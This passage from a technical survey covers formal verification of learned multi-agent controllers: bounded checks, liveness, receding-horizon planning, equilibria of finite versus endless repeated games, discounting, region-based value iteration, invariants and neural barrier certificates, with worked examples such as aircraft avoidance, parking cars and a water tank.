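| 49 | 4.90 | 3.14 |
| 50 | 5.00 | 3.18 |

A ten-step check passes both systems, although one fails later and the other never does. It helps to record how far x is from the limit at each step, as well as whether the system passes. MILP solvers can compute this distance by maximising x. A shrinking distance is a reason to check more steps, but it doesn't prove that the system will fail, because the distance also shrinks at every step in the damped system, which is safe.

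### What a pass at K permits one to claim

If a system passes a sound check of every step up to K, the property holds through step K from every start in the given set and for every behaviour the model allows. We cannot infer from this how likely the property is to hold at later steps. The drifting system, for example, passes 49 checks in a row and is certain to fail the 50th.

We also can't reuse the proof after K steps. A proof about the first ten steps from x = 0 does not cover the next ten, which start from x = 1. In VerticalCAS, the proof assumes that 25 seconds remain and that the last advisory was "clear of conflict". Ten steps later, 15 seconds remain and the networks may have issued a different advisory.

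We can cover 25 steps with three shorter checks, but the second must start from every state the system could be in at step 10. We compute a set that contains all those states, check the next ten steps from it, and repeat this for the last five. Each program is smaller, but the sets usually include states the system can't reach, so the later checks may raise false alarms. For the drifting system, each set is a single point. Ten-step checks from 0, 1, 2 and 3 pass, and the one from 4 finds the violation at its last step.

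The limits of the claim matter most when other proofs depend on it. Biere and colleagues warn that if engineers verify one module and then assume it works when verifying another, a single missed violation can invalidate the whole proof. The same could happen with agents. If we prove that one aircraft is safe by assuming that the other always obeys its advisories, but we checked that assumption for only ten steps, the proof covers only those ten steps.

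### Goals without a deadline

Searching the first K steps for violations is useless for liveness properties without a deadline. No finite part of a run can violate a property such as "the aircraft eventually level off", so a system whose aircraft never level off passes for every K.

We can instead check whether every run levels off within K steps. If every run does, the property also holds without a deadline. If some run doesn't, we know only that K was too small for that run, unless it returns exactly to an earlier state before levelling off. It can then repeat the same steps forever, so the property without a deadline fails.

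Hosseini and colleagues searched up to 20 steps to find out whether learned controllers always eventually swing a pendulum upright. They ran twelve checks, with three controllers and four definitions of "upright". Three hit the time limit of 10,000 seconds. When a search of this kind reaches its maximum depth without an answer, the tool returns "unknown".

Biere and colleagues show that if the property holds in a finite system, some deadline works for all runs, so raising K eventually proves it. With real numbers, there may be no such deadline. Suppose x starts anywhere from 0 to 1 and doubles at each step, and the property is that x is eventually either 0 or at least 1. Every run satisfies this, but a run that starts at 1/1,024 needs 10 steps, and one that starts at about a millionth needs 20. Every K is too small for some starting value, so raising K never proves the property.

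Recurring goals are harder still. The property "every request eventually gets an answer" also covers requests that arrive after step K, so it may fail later even if the system answers every request in the first K steps within one second.

### Replanning every few steps

Many controllers plan K steps ahead, carry out only the first few, and then plan again from wherever they are. Engineers call this receding-horizon control. Even if each plan is checked for all K steps, a safe plan now doesn't guarantee that another will exist when the controller needs it.

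For example, the drifting system might have a brake that can lower the drift by 0.01 per step. The controller replans after every step and brakes only if x would otherwise reach 5 within the next three steps. With full braking from x = 4.5, x rises by 0.09, then 0.08, and so on, and comes to rest at 4.95. From 4.6, even full braking is too late, because x would pass 5 before coming to rest.

At 4.5, three steps without braking lead to 4.8, so the controller doesn't brake. At 4.6, they lead to 4.9, so it still doesn't brake. At 4.7, they lead to 5.0, so it brakes as hard as it can. The next three values are 4.79, 4.87 and 4.94, which pass the check, but the fourth is 5.00. Every step before the violation belonged to a plan that was safe for three steps, but once x reached 4.6, no plan could have prevented the violation.

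A longer horizon would solve the problem here, but we would need to know the braking distance to choose it. Alternatively, we can require every plan to bring x to rest below 5. If the controller later finds no better plan, it can safely finish the old one and stay at rest. Because every plan ends in an invariant, a set of states where the system can remain safely forever, the guarantee no longer depends on the number of steps.

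With several agents, the safe option has to work whatever the others do, even if they are replanning too. If the agents compute a new K-stage equilibrium each time they replan, they play only the first moves of each plan before replacing it. Those moves may have made sense only because of the later moves in the plan. Each plan also ignores everything after its last stage, as when one car never parked because the game ended after six moves. The moves the agents actually make therefore need not form an equilibrium of any longer game, even if every plan was an equilibrium when they computed it.

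## How equilibria change when there is no last round

When we check a fixed system, a horizon that is too short misses later violations, but what we prove about the first K steps stays true. In a game, however, agents choose their early moves with later ones in mind, so adding or removing a last round can change what they do in the first round.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect.

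| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent scores higher by defecting whatever the other agent does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium of a single round, although both agents would score higher if they both cooperated.

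Now suppose they play ten rounds, see each other's past choices, and know that the tenth round is the last. In round 10 there is no later round to affect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round 9 can change that, so both defect in round 9 as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, both always defect, and each gets 10 points instead of 30. The same holds for any known, finite number of rounds. Allowing empty threats doesn't help either, because an agent can always get at least 1 point per round by defecting, so no threat can leave it with less than it already gets.

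With endless play and a discount factor γ, the agents can cooperate. Suppose each agent cooperates until somebody defects, and from then on defects forever. If both follow this rule, each receives

3 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3/(1 − γ).

An agent that defects now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round:

5 + γ + γ² + … = 5 + γ/(1 − γ).

Multiplying both totals by 1 − γ shows that cooperating is at least as good if 3 ≥ 5 − 4γ, or γ ≥ 1/2. The threat is credible because permanent defection is itself an equilibrium. If γ is below 1/2, no equilibrium has both agents cooperating in every round, because no punishment can reduce an agent's payoff below 1 point per round.

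We can also read γ as the probability that another round follows. At γ = 1/2 the game lasts two rounds on average, yet the agents can cooperate, whereas in a game of exactly a million rounds they can't. The agents can cooperate only if there is never a round they know to be the last.

Cooperation isn't guaranteed, though, because permanent defection remains an equilibrium of the endless game. Many other patterns can be equilibria too. In one, agent 1 always cooperates while agent 2 alternates between cooperating and defecting, and both defect permanently if either departs from this pattern. This is an equilibrium when γ is at least 0.85, and in the long run agent 1 averages 1.5 points per round and agent 2 averages 4.

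Results of this kind are called folk theorems. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved one for discounted games in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. If the agents are patient enough, they can reach in equilibrium any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each agent more than the others could hold it down to. With three or more agents, the theorem also requires a technical condition. No algorithm can decide which payoffs are possible in equilibrium for every endless game, but the folk theorem largely answers that question when patient agents repeat one simple game.

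### When a known last round does no harm

Cooperation unravels in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma because the one-round game has only one equilibrium, so players can't use the last round to punish earlier defection. Benoit and Krishna (1985), in *Finitely Repeated Games*, showed that many other games don't unravel. Under weak conditions, a long enough finite game has subgame-perfect equilibria whose average payoffs come close to any payoffs the folk theorem allows.

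For example, we can give each agent a third option, sabotage. If both choose it, each gets −2, and if only one does, each gets −3. Mutual sabotage is then a second equilibrium, because an agent that switches alone to another option drops from −2 to −3. In a ten-round game, the agents can now agree to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, and to sabotage in all remaining rounds if either deviates earlier. An agent that defects in round 9 gains 2 points immediately but loses 3 in round 10, so neither deviates. Each agent gets 28 points, nearly three times its payoff without the sabotage option.

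A longer game doesn't need more final rounds for the threat, so those rounds lower its average payoff less. Here the average is 2.8 points per round over ten rounds and 2.98 over a hundred.

Backward induction can miss such equilibria. If it always picks the equilibrium with the highest total, it picks mutual defection in round 10 regardless of what happened before. This removes the threat, so each agent gets 10 points again. Strategies that depend only on the current state and stage have the same problem, because a repeated game is always in the same state. Yan and colleagues' program for the whole tree can find the better equilibrium because it keeps separate strategies for separate histories.

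Benoit and Krishna assumed that every agent has at least two different equilibrium payoffs in the one-round game. Smith (1995), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for the Perfect Finite Horizon Folk Theorem*, found that having one such agent can be enough to make threats against the others possible in turn. In Smith's three-player example, players 1 and 2 always get a payoff of 2 in a one-round equilibrium, while player 3 can get either 2 or 3. The threat of getting 2 instead of 3 at the end can make player 3 take an action it would otherwise avoid. That action lowers player 2's equilibrium payoff from 2 to 1, so player 2 can be threatened too. When threats control the actions of both players 2 and 3, player 1's best payoff falls from 2 to 0.

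Without discounting, player 2 has more than one possible equilibrium payoff only if the game has at least 5 rounds, and player 1 only if it has at least 19. Checking only ten rounds would therefore give the false impression that player 1's equilibrium payoff is fixed.

The folk theorem holds for long finite games if the chain reaches every player. A player it cannot reach gets the same average payoff per round as in a single-round game, in every equilibrium of a finite game of any length. In the prisoner's dilemma the chain never starts, so this applies to both players.

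### Agents that settle for almost the best

Cooperation can also survive a last round in an approximate equilibrium, where agents don't change strategy for a small gain. Roy Radner applied this idea to firms that compete over a long but limited period, in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980).

In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose both agents cooperate until somebody defects. An agent then does best by defecting only in the last round, which gains it 2 points. Over 200 rounds, that raises its average payoff by 0.01 points per round. If agents ignore gains of that size, they can cooperate in all 200 rounds.

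However, the gain is small only when averaged over the whole game. In round 200, the agent chooses between 3 points and 5. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) therefore distinguishes between near-equilibria judged from the start of the game and those judged at the moment of deviation. By the second standard, if the agents don't randomise and ignore only gains of less than 1 point, defecting in every round is again the only near-equilibrium.

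Radner also considered an intermediate standard, which averages gains over the current and remaining rounds. Suppose agents ignore average gains of up to 0.05 points per round. In a game of 1,000 rounds, they can cooperate for 961 rounds and defect in the last 39. An agent that defects one round early gains 2 points, which averages 0.05 per round over that round and the 39 after it.

For a fixed number of rounds, a small enough tolerance rules out these cooperative outcomes. In the ten-round game, a player who cooperates in the last round loses at least 1 point, or 0.1 per round on average, so any tolerance below 0.1 leaves only defection among strategies that don't randomise. The longer the game, the smaller this tolerance has to be. A numerical solver that works with average payoffs could therefore accept cooperation as an equilibrium of a long finite game, even though it isn't an exact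 equilibrium.

Limited memory can have a similar effect. If an agent's opponent cooperates until someone defects, the agent needs at least ten states to defect for the first time in round 10. A deterministic automaton with at most nine states must therefore either defect by round 9 or never defect first. Defecting in round 9 gains 2 points in that round and loses 2 in round 10, and defecting earlier loses more. Cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium among such agents, even though the game has a last round.

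### Which horizon to put in the model

In their synthesis *The Folk Theorems for Repeated Games* (1998), Benoit and Krishna discuss the economist Ariel Rubinstein's proposal to model even short games of known length as endless, on the grounds that players generally perceive them that way. Benoit and Krishna object that it would be odd for otherwise rational players to see twenty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma as infinitely many. The endless model fits the cooperation that experimenters observe in finite games, but it does little to explain why behaviour typically changes near the end.

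Endless play isn't enough for cooperation either. Benoit and Krishna describe a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets *x*, and the cooperator gets −3. The discount factor starts close to 1 but declines towards 1/2 as play goes on.

Late in the game, future cooperation is worth about 2(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2 points. If x = 5, defecting gains 3 points immediately, so the agents can't cooperate at that stage, and cooperation unravels from there back to the first round. If x = 4, defecting gains only 2 points, and patient agents can reach any payoffs that the folk theorem allows. Both games have the same time structure, so to tell whether agents can cooperate, we need to know not only that play is endless but also that they always have enough future payoff at stake to deter defection.

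To choose between a model with a last round and one without, an engineer needs to know what the learned agents can observe and remember. A model without a last round may predict cooperation that never happens if the agents know when their interaction ends. If they don't know, stopping the model after K rounds may lead it to predict defection that only the cut-off causes.

### Discounting as an alternative to a cut-off

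Discounting gives later stages less weight, but the game still has no last stage. We can also use the discount factor to work out the error from stopping the calculation after K steps.

Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R. The first step has weight 1, the second γ, the third γ², and so on, so the steps we leave out have a total value of at most

γᴷR + γᴷ⁺¹R + γᴷ⁺²R + … = γᴷ · R/(1 − γ).

We solve for K to keep this error below a chosen limit. The table uses R = 1 and an error of at most 0.01.

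| Discount factor γ | Steps needed | Largest possible total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 917 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 11,508 | 1,000 |

Each further 9 in the discount factor, such as going from 0.9 to 0.99, multiplies the number of steps K by more than ten. A formula gives this K, whereas no algorithm can compute a sufficient K for an unbounded safety property in general. But K can still be too large to use in practice. In the two-aircraft game, a state can have 36 successors, so a tree for 66 steps could have more than 10¹⁰² final states.

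The same error bound, E = γᴷ · R/(1 − γ), applies to equilibria. Suppose the agents play an equilibrium of the game that stops after K steps, then do anything afterwards. No deviation can raise an agent's payoff from the first K steps, and a deviation can gain at most E after that, because the later rewards are worth no more than E in total. The strategies are therefore a near-equilibrium of the endless game, with a tolerance of E as judged from the start.

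Carmona's *On Games of Perfect Information* (2003) uses a similar argument for games in which only one player moves at a time. The proof replaces each player's payoff with a rounded one that depends only on the first k periods, solves the simplified game by backward induction, and shows that the solution is a near-equilibrium of the original game.

### From truncated games to the endless one

This argument yields some near-equilibria of the endless game, but it can miss the most interesting ones. In the prisoner's dilemma with γ = 0.9, the exact equilibrium of every truncated game is to defect throughout. This is also an equilibrium of the endless game, but so is permanent cooperation, which is not an exact equilibrium of any truncated game, however large K is.

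In *Subgame-Perfect Equilibria of Finite- and Infinite-Horizon Games* (1983, reprinted in 2008), Fudenberg and Levine showed how to recover the missing equilibria from near-equilibria of the truncated games. A set of strategies is a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the endless game if and only if it is the limit of near-equilibria of truncated games, where the tolerance shrinks to zero as the games' length grows without bound.

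We can test this on the rule "cooperate until somebody defects". With γ = 0.9, the best deviation in a game truncated to K rounds is to defect in the last round. The gain, discounted to the start, is 2γᴷ⁻¹, which is 0.77 for ten rounds and 0.002 for 66. It shrinks to zero as K grows, so the rule is an equilibrium of the endless game. With γ = 0.4, an agent can gain at least 2 − 2 · 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 by defecting in the first round, no matter how long the game is. The tolerance can't shrink to zero, so the rule is not an equilibrium, which agrees with the threshold of γ = 1/2.

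The theorem requires the game to be continuous at infinity. This means that for every margin, however small, there is a step after which nothing the agents do can change a payoff, measured from the start of the game, by more than that margin. Games with bounded rewards and a constant discount factor below 1 satisfy this condition.

In the game with the runner and the snowball, getting home in round 1,000 is worth as much as getting home in round 1, so the equilibria of its truncated games lead to the runner's worst strategy in the endless one. Mailath and colleagues give a simpler example with a single player who may stop at any time. Valued from the start, stopping at time *t* is worth 1 − γ²ᵗ, so waiting longer is always better, but never stopping is worth 0. In a game that ends at time K, the player stops at the last moment. As K grows, this strategy approaches never stopping.

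Fudenberg and Levine judge near-equilibria from the start of the game. If they judged them at the moment of deviation, the last-round gain in the prisoner's dilemma would always be 2 points, and cooperation would never appear as a limit.

### Solving a game region by region

In a two-agent zero-sum game, where one agent's gain is the other's loss, the choice of equilibrium is no longer a problem because all equilibria give the same payoffs. The first agent's equilibrium payoff is called the value of the game. With discounting, cutting the game off after K steps changes the value by no more than the truncation error.

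In *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Yan, Santos and colleagues (2022) use this to solve endless games with neural perception. Their method computes the value for every starting state, whereas the tree in their finite-horizon work covers only one. This is hard because a continuous environment has infinitely many states, and a computer can't store a separate value for each.

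The method is a form of value iteration. It starts by setting the value of every state to zero and then repeatedly applies the update

V_new(s) = max over p, min over q, of Σ p(a) · q(b) · [r(s, a, b) + γ · V̄_old(s, a, b)].

Here p and q are the probabilities with which the two agents choose their actions *a* and *b*, r is the immediate reward, and V̄_old is the average old value of the possible next states. Each update solves a one-off zero-sum game, which requires only a linear program. After K updates, V is exactly the value of the game that stops after K steps. Value iteration is therefore backward induction for all starting states at once, and each update makes the game one step longer.

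Yan and colleagues store V by dividing the environment into finitely many regions, with V constant on each. Suppose a car can move half a metre to the right per step on a four-metre road. It gets a reward of 1 at each step at which its network outputs "at the parking space", which happens from 3 metres onwards. After one update, V is 1 from 3 metres onwards and 0 elsewhere. After the second, V is 1 + γ from 3 metres onwards, γ between 2.5 and 3 metres, and 0 elsewhere. The second update therefore adds a boundary at 2.5 metres, one step back from the boundary at 3, and the third adds another at 2 metres. Because V is constant on each region, the algorithm needs to solve only one small game per region, at any state inside it.

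This requires three assumptions.

- Each agent's perception is constant on finitely many regions. A network that assigns each input to one of finitely many classes usually satisfies this, and for ReLU networks the regions have flat boundaries.
- The rewards are also constant on finitely many regions. A penalty for being less than 100 feet apart satisfies this, but a reward equal to the distance does not.
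- Tracing finitely many regions back through one step of the environment gives finitely many regions again. Linear equations of motion that can be run backwards satisfy this.

Yan and colleagues prove that V then remains constant on each of finitely many regions after every update and converges to the true value. They also assume that both agents see the whole state.

The test has two cars in a square measuring four by four units, with two parking spaces. At each step, each car moves half a unit in one of four directions, or parks if it perceives that it has reached a space. Car 1's goal is to reach its chosen space without a crash, while car 2's is to crash into car 1 and keep it from parking. If car 2 appears closer to car 1's chosen space and both cars approach it, car 1 picks again at random from the two spaces.

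Perception is limited to a four-by-four grid, so the model counts two cars in the same cell as having crashed. At each step, Car 1 gets 1,000 points if it is at its space and does not appear to have crashed, 500 if it is there but appears to have crashed, and −1,000 if it appears to have crashed elsewhere. The discount factor is 0.6.

The prototype finished after 46 updates and 3,825 seconds, a little over an hour. The regions settled into an eight-by-eight grid for each car, which gives 64 × 64 = 4,096 combinations for each of car 1's two possible goals. The grid stopped getting finer because two half-unit steps exactly equal one cell, so boundaries the algorithm traced back twice landed on existing ones. With steps of 0.3 units, the grid could grow to 40 by 40 for each car, or 2.56 million combinations per goal. With less convenient numbers, every update might add new regions.

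This test provides limited evidence about neural networks because it used a linear classifier for perception, whose boundaries form a regular grid. Yan and colleagues also show the regions of a ReLU network with ten hidden units, but report no solution for the game with that network. The much larger VerticalCAS networks could have far more regions before the first update.

The algorithm stops once an update changes V by less than a chosen amount, here 10⁻⁶. Yan and colleagues caution that this does not guarantee an error below that amount. With discounting, however, if the last update changed V by at most *d* in every state, the remaining error is at most γ*d*/(1 − γ), which is 1.5*d* at γ = 0.6 and 99*d* at γ = 0.99. Calculating this bound requires the largest change over all regions, so comparing V only at a sample of points, one option that Yan and colleagues suggest, does not establish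 it.

Their second algorithm, policy iteration, alternates between evaluating the agents' current strategies and improving them. They expect it to converge faster because it doesn't have to solve a one-off game for every region. They proved that it converges but did not implement it, because it needs a more complicated distributed program.

### When one agent sees less than the other

A car's network may report only that a pedestrian is near the kerb, which is compatible with many exact positions. To choose well, the car needs a belief, which assigns a probability to each state consistent with its observations so far. The value of the game then depends on this belief, so the algorithm has to work with probability distributions over a continuous space.

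Yan and colleagues' 2023 model has two agents, only one of which has a partial view. They trace each network output back to the states that produce it, which gives regions with flat boundaries, and they represent a belief by finitely many weighted sample states, called particles. The follow-up, *HSVI-based Online Minimax Strategies for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, lets the network's output depend on the agent's local state as well as on the environment.

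Giving one agent full information keeps the problem manageable. If both agents had partial views, each would need beliefs about the other's beliefs, beliefs about those, and so on. The assumption is also cautious for safety, because a strategy that works for the car against a pedestrian who sees everything and wants a collision will work at least as well against any real pedestrian. However, the car may appear unable to avoid a crash that no real pedestrian would cause.

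### Why the method needs opposed interests

Yan and colleagues call the zero-sum model too limiting for agents with distinct goals, such as the two pilots. They use an entirely different method for their finite-horizon equilibria.

Value iteration relies on each one-off game having a single value that changes only slightly when the payoffs do, which is why each update brings V closer to the answer. If the agents have separate goals, V can jump when the selected equilibrium switches, as the total did in the earlier two-stage game, so the updates may never converge.

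Even if value iteration converges, it may miss the equilibria we care about. Consider a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual defection gives each agent 1 per round and mutual cooperation gives 3. Value iteration starts with future payoffs set to zero, so both agents defect. The next update adds the same future payoff to every cell of the table, so both defect again. With γ = 0.9, the values converge to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 for each agent, although permanent cooperation would give 30. Each update only adds one more round to a finite game, so the agents keep defecting as they would if they knew which round was last.

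To find cooperative equilibria, an algorithm would have to track all possible equilibrium payoffs so that it could use the bad ones as threats. In a continuous environment, it would have to store a set of these payoffs for every region. Yan and colleagues list agents with separate goals as future work for the zero-sum method.

### Why discounting suits safety poorly

The parking test also shows a problem with discounting. In one corner of the square, car 1 can't avoid a crash before it reaches its space. Its computed strategy is to move away from the space, because discounting shrinks the penalty for a later crash. At a discount factor of 0.6, a 1,000-point crash penalty is worth 600 points if the crash happens one step later and about 6 if it happens ten steps later.

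A delay can be useful if something might change in the meantime, such as the other driver noticing the danger, but the model should then include that possibility. The discount factor makes a later crash count for less even if it is certain to happen.

Discounting also combines how likely a crash is and when it would happen into a single number. An engineer who sees only an expected penalty of 6 points can't tell whether it means a certain crash in ten steps or a 0.6% chance of one now.

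In a VerticalCAS encounter, a discount factor of 0.9 per second would reduce the weight of a collision after 40 seconds to 1.5%. A collision penalty of 1,000 points would then count as about 15 at the start, so a pilot would accept the collision to save 20 points of fuel. A discount factor of 0.99 keeps 67% of the weight after 40 seconds, but later collisions still count for almost nothing. With that factor, a system that is certain to collide at step 700 and one that never collides differ in value by only 0.9 points out of 1,000, so a calculation with a tolerance of 1 point can't distinguish them.

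No discount factor below 1 avoids this, because "never a collision" is not continuous at infinity. A collision violates it just as much at step 10,000 as at step 1. Discounting is reasonable for fuel or travel time, and for interactions that have a constant chance of ending at each step. We can use it for those and require safety separately, as a condition every strategy must satisfy at every step.

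## How to prove properties for all time

Unbounded safety is undecidable in general, but we can still prove it for many particular systems. A method may prove the property, refute it, or stop without an answer, so it helps to know which of these outcomes are possible with each method.

### Invariants

In the damped system from earlier, x starts at 0, and each step multiplies it by 0.98 and adds 0.1. One line of algebra proves that x stays below 5 forever, which checking more steps cannot do. If x is below 5, its next value is below 0.98 · 5 + 0.1 = 5. The set 0 ≤ x < 5 is therefore an invariant, meaning that it contains every starting state and the system cannot leave it. Every state in this set is safe, so the system is always safe.

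To show that a set is an invariant, we only need to reason about one step, which a MILP solver can do. Hosseini and Lomuscio try the simplest candidate, the set of all safe states. If every step from a safe state leads to a safe state, a system that starts safe stays safe. For agents with memory, they also allow for every hidden state the network could be in.

This candidate often fails. Two aircraft that are 101 feet apart and closing at 20 feet per second meet the 100-foot criterion but violate it a second later. The proof then fails even if no real encounter ever leads to that first state.

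We can prove more by looking K steps ahead from the actual starting states. Suppose every run is safe for K steps and is back in the starting set at step K. It then behaves like a new run, so it is safe for another K steps and back in the set at step 2K, and so on forever. Both conditions are bounded properties, so we can check them with the methods for K steps.

Suppose a controller checks a water tank once an hour. If the level is at most 2 metres, the controller pumps in 3 metres of water. Otherwise the pump stays off, and the level falls by 38 to 42%. The tank starts with 1.3 to 2 metres of water, and the level must never fall below 1.3 metres.

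| Hour | Lowest possible level (metres) | Highest possible level (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.30 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.49 | 3.10 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.92 |

A tank that starts between 1.3 and 2 metres is always back in that range after three hours and never falls below 1.3 on the way, so it is safe forever. The set of all safe levels would not have worked as an invariant, because a tank at 2.1 metres can fall to 1.22 in an hour. A tank that starts between 1.3 and 2 metres never reaches 2.1.

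The whole state, including the agents' memory, has to return to the starting set. A robot back at its starting position may act differently the second time if its memory has changed. In VerticalCAS, the countdown τ falls by one each second, so a run that starts with 25 seconds left can't return to its starting set.

### Growing and shrinking sets

Hosseini and colleagues search for invariants automatically. One search starts with the initial states and adds the states reachable after one step, two steps and so on. If a step adds nothing new, the set is an invariant, and the property holds if every state in it is safe. For the tank, the set stops growing at hour 3. If the search reaches an unsafe state, the property is false.

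The other search starts with every state the model allows, whether or not the system can reach it, and computes which states are possible after one step, two steps and so on. If every state still possible after t steps is safe, every run is safe from step t onwards. We then only need to check the first t steps from the real starting states.

Neither search proves that the damped system stays below 5. The growing set gains a new value at every step (0, 0.1, 0.198 and so on). If the shrinking set starts with all values from 0 to 10, its upper end after t steps is 5 + 5 · 0.98ᵗ, which always stays above 5. With a limit of 6, the shrinking search succeeds after 80 steps. Whether a search finishes can therefore depend on the gap between the system's behaviour and the limit.

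Hosseini and colleagues tested both searches on Cart Pole, in which a controller balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The property is that the pole never tilts beyond a given angle and the cart never moves more than 1 unit from the centre. The checks had a maximum depth of nine steps and a time limit of 10,000 seconds. The table shows how long each check took and the step at which it ended.

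| Recurrent layers | 4.5° | 6° | 9° | 18° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, 16 units | 2.7 s, step 2 | 2.3 s, step 1 | 2.0 s, step 1 | 2.3 s, step 1 |
| One, 32 units | 41.3 s, step 3 | timeout | 7,571 s, step 8 | timeout |
| Two, 16 units each | 9.8 s, step 1 | 5.3 s, step 1 | 9.3 s, step 1 | 11.7 s, step 2 |

The tool refuted all four properties for the smallest controller and proved all four for the two-layer controller. For the 32-unit controller, it found an invariant at 4.5 degrees.

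These results don't fit the stated set-up, in which every run starts with an upright pole at the centre. A pole that never tilts beyond 4.5 degrees never tilts beyond 18 either, so the proof for 32 units at 4.5 degrees should have settled the other three columns. If the smallest controller's pole exceeds 18 degrees after one step, it has also exceeded 4.5 degrees, but the tool needed two steps to find that. The shrinking search can't have succeeded after one step if it began with every state, because a cart standing still 4.8 units from the centre is still far outside the limit a step later. The searches may have started from sets that depend on the angle limit, so it is unclear which starting states the proofs cover.

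Invariants have an advantage over K-step checks when the model is approximate, as in Cart Pole, where piecewise-linear functions replace sines and cosines. In a K-step check, the approximation error can grow with every step. To prove an invariant, we only have to allow for the error of a single step, and the proof covers all later steps.

### Learned barrier certificates

If the automatic searches fail, we can guess an invariant and check it. We can write the guess as a barrier certificate, a function *h* that is negative in every unsafe state and non-negative in every starting state, and that can't go from non-negative to negative as the system moves. The states where *h* is at least 0 then form an invariant.

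For the damped system, let h(x) = 5 − x and call values above 5 unsafe. After one step, *h* becomes

5 − (0.98x + 0.1) = 0.98 · (5 − x),

which is 0.98 times its old value. It shrinks but never becomes negative. With constant drift, *h* loses 0.1 at every step and eventually does become negative, so this function is not a certificate.

For systems with many variables, researchers train a neural network to serve as *h*. Training only makes the conditions hold at sample states, so they must still be proved for all the states in between. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a common procedure, in which a learner proposes a certificate, a verifier looks for states that violate the conditions, and any it finds become new training data. If the verifier shows that no state violates the conditions, the certificate is a proof,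 regardless of how the network was trained.

The verifier may be an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and numerical conditions can all hold at once. Some verifiers test conditions that are sufficient but not necessary, so a certificate that fails the test may still be valid. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a certificate made of ReLU units to be valid, so its method can also show that a certificate is invalid. The system may still be safe in that case, since another certificate may work.

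A single barrier function of every agent's state soon has too many inputs to train or verify as the number of agents grows. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) gives each agent its own barrier function, *h*, which depends on its own state and those of a limited number of neighbours. The rate at which an agent's *h* changes must be at least a weighted sum of its own *h* and its neighbours', where the neighbours' weights are not negative. If one agent's *h* is the first to fall to zero, its own term in the sum is zero and the other terms are not negative, so its *h* can't fall any further and no agent can be the first to leave the safe set.

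The agents must also reach their goals, which a barrier can't guarantee, because a robot that never moves may be perfectly safe. Zhou and colleagues therefore train a second function for each agent, a Lyapunov function *V*, which is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. A simple condition would require every agent's *V* to fall all the time, but then no robot could step aside for another. Their condition allows an agent's *V* to rise temporarily if its neighbours are far from their goals. For two agents, it might be

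rate of V₁ ≤ −2V₁ + V₂,  rate of V₂ ≤ V₁ − 2V₂.

If V₁ is 1 and V₂ is 3, V₁ may rise at a rate of up to 1, but V₂ must fall at a rate of at least 5. Adding the two conditions shows that the total V₁ + V₂ always falls at a rate at least equal to its current size. The total therefore halves at least every 0.7 time units, so both agents approach their goals.

The verifier works with discrete time steps and a learned model of the agents' motion, so Zhou and colleagues require every condition to hold with a margin for both sources of error. They measure the model's error on a grid of states and treat the largest value as a bound for all states. The error could be larger between grid points, so the proof depends on an assumption that the measurement doesn't establish. They could close this gap by also bounding how fast the error can change between grid points.

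Zhou and colleagues test the method on four robots that move in formation past three obstacles, and on a line of four vehicles. In simulation, the robots reach their goals and keep a safe distance from the obstacles and from each other. To avoid training larger teams from scratch, they propose reusing certificates from small teams. But their theorem requires matching each agent in the new team with a different agent in the certified one, so as stated it covers only teams of the same size or smaller. To cover larger teams, it would have to allow several new agents to match the same original agent.

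### Runs that repeat themselves

An invariant can also disprove a goal that has no deadline. If a run enters a set of states that it cannot leave, and none of them is a goal state, it will never reach the goal. Another way is to find a lasso, which is a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal.

With real-valued variables, a system may rarely return to exactly the same state. If x starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by −0.5, it never repeats a value, so no lasso can show that it never reaches 2. The invariant that x stays between −1 and 1 does show this, because multiplying any value in that range by −0.5 gives another value in the range. Lassos are easier to find when the environment has choices, since a solver may be able to pick gusts of wind that push a craft back to exactly where it was.

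Searching for lassos requires exact sets of reachable states. Bound propagation adds states that no run visits, and a "return" to such a state doesn't show that any run loops. Extra states do less harm when proving invariants, because they can prevent a proof but can't make a false invariant appear to hold.

The algorithm printed in Hosseini and colleagues' paper checks only whether the sets of possible states overlap, which is not enough even if the sets are exact. Suppose x starts at 0 or 1 and grows by 1 per step, and the goal is to reach 10. The possible values are 0 and 1 at the start and 1 and 2 after one step. Because 1 appears in both sets, the algorithm would report that some run never reaches 10. But the two 1s belong to different runs, and every run reaches 10. A correct search must require the same state to appear twice in a single run, which a MILP can express by setting two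 states of that run equal.

This matters for the Pendulum experiment described earlier because the pendulum's starting position is uncertain. With a range of starting positions, the sets for different steps can easily overlap even if no run repeats itself. A refutation from this experiment is therefore reliable only if the tool checked for repetition within a single run.

The checks took 32 to 183 seconds for a controller with one layer of 10 recurrent units, and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds for one with 20. For a controller with two layers of 10 units, three of the four checks timed out and the fourth took 8,626 seconds. Seven of the twelve checks reached the maximum depth of 20 steps, and bound propagation alone settled none of them. Hosseini and colleagues conclude that the smallest controller performed worst.

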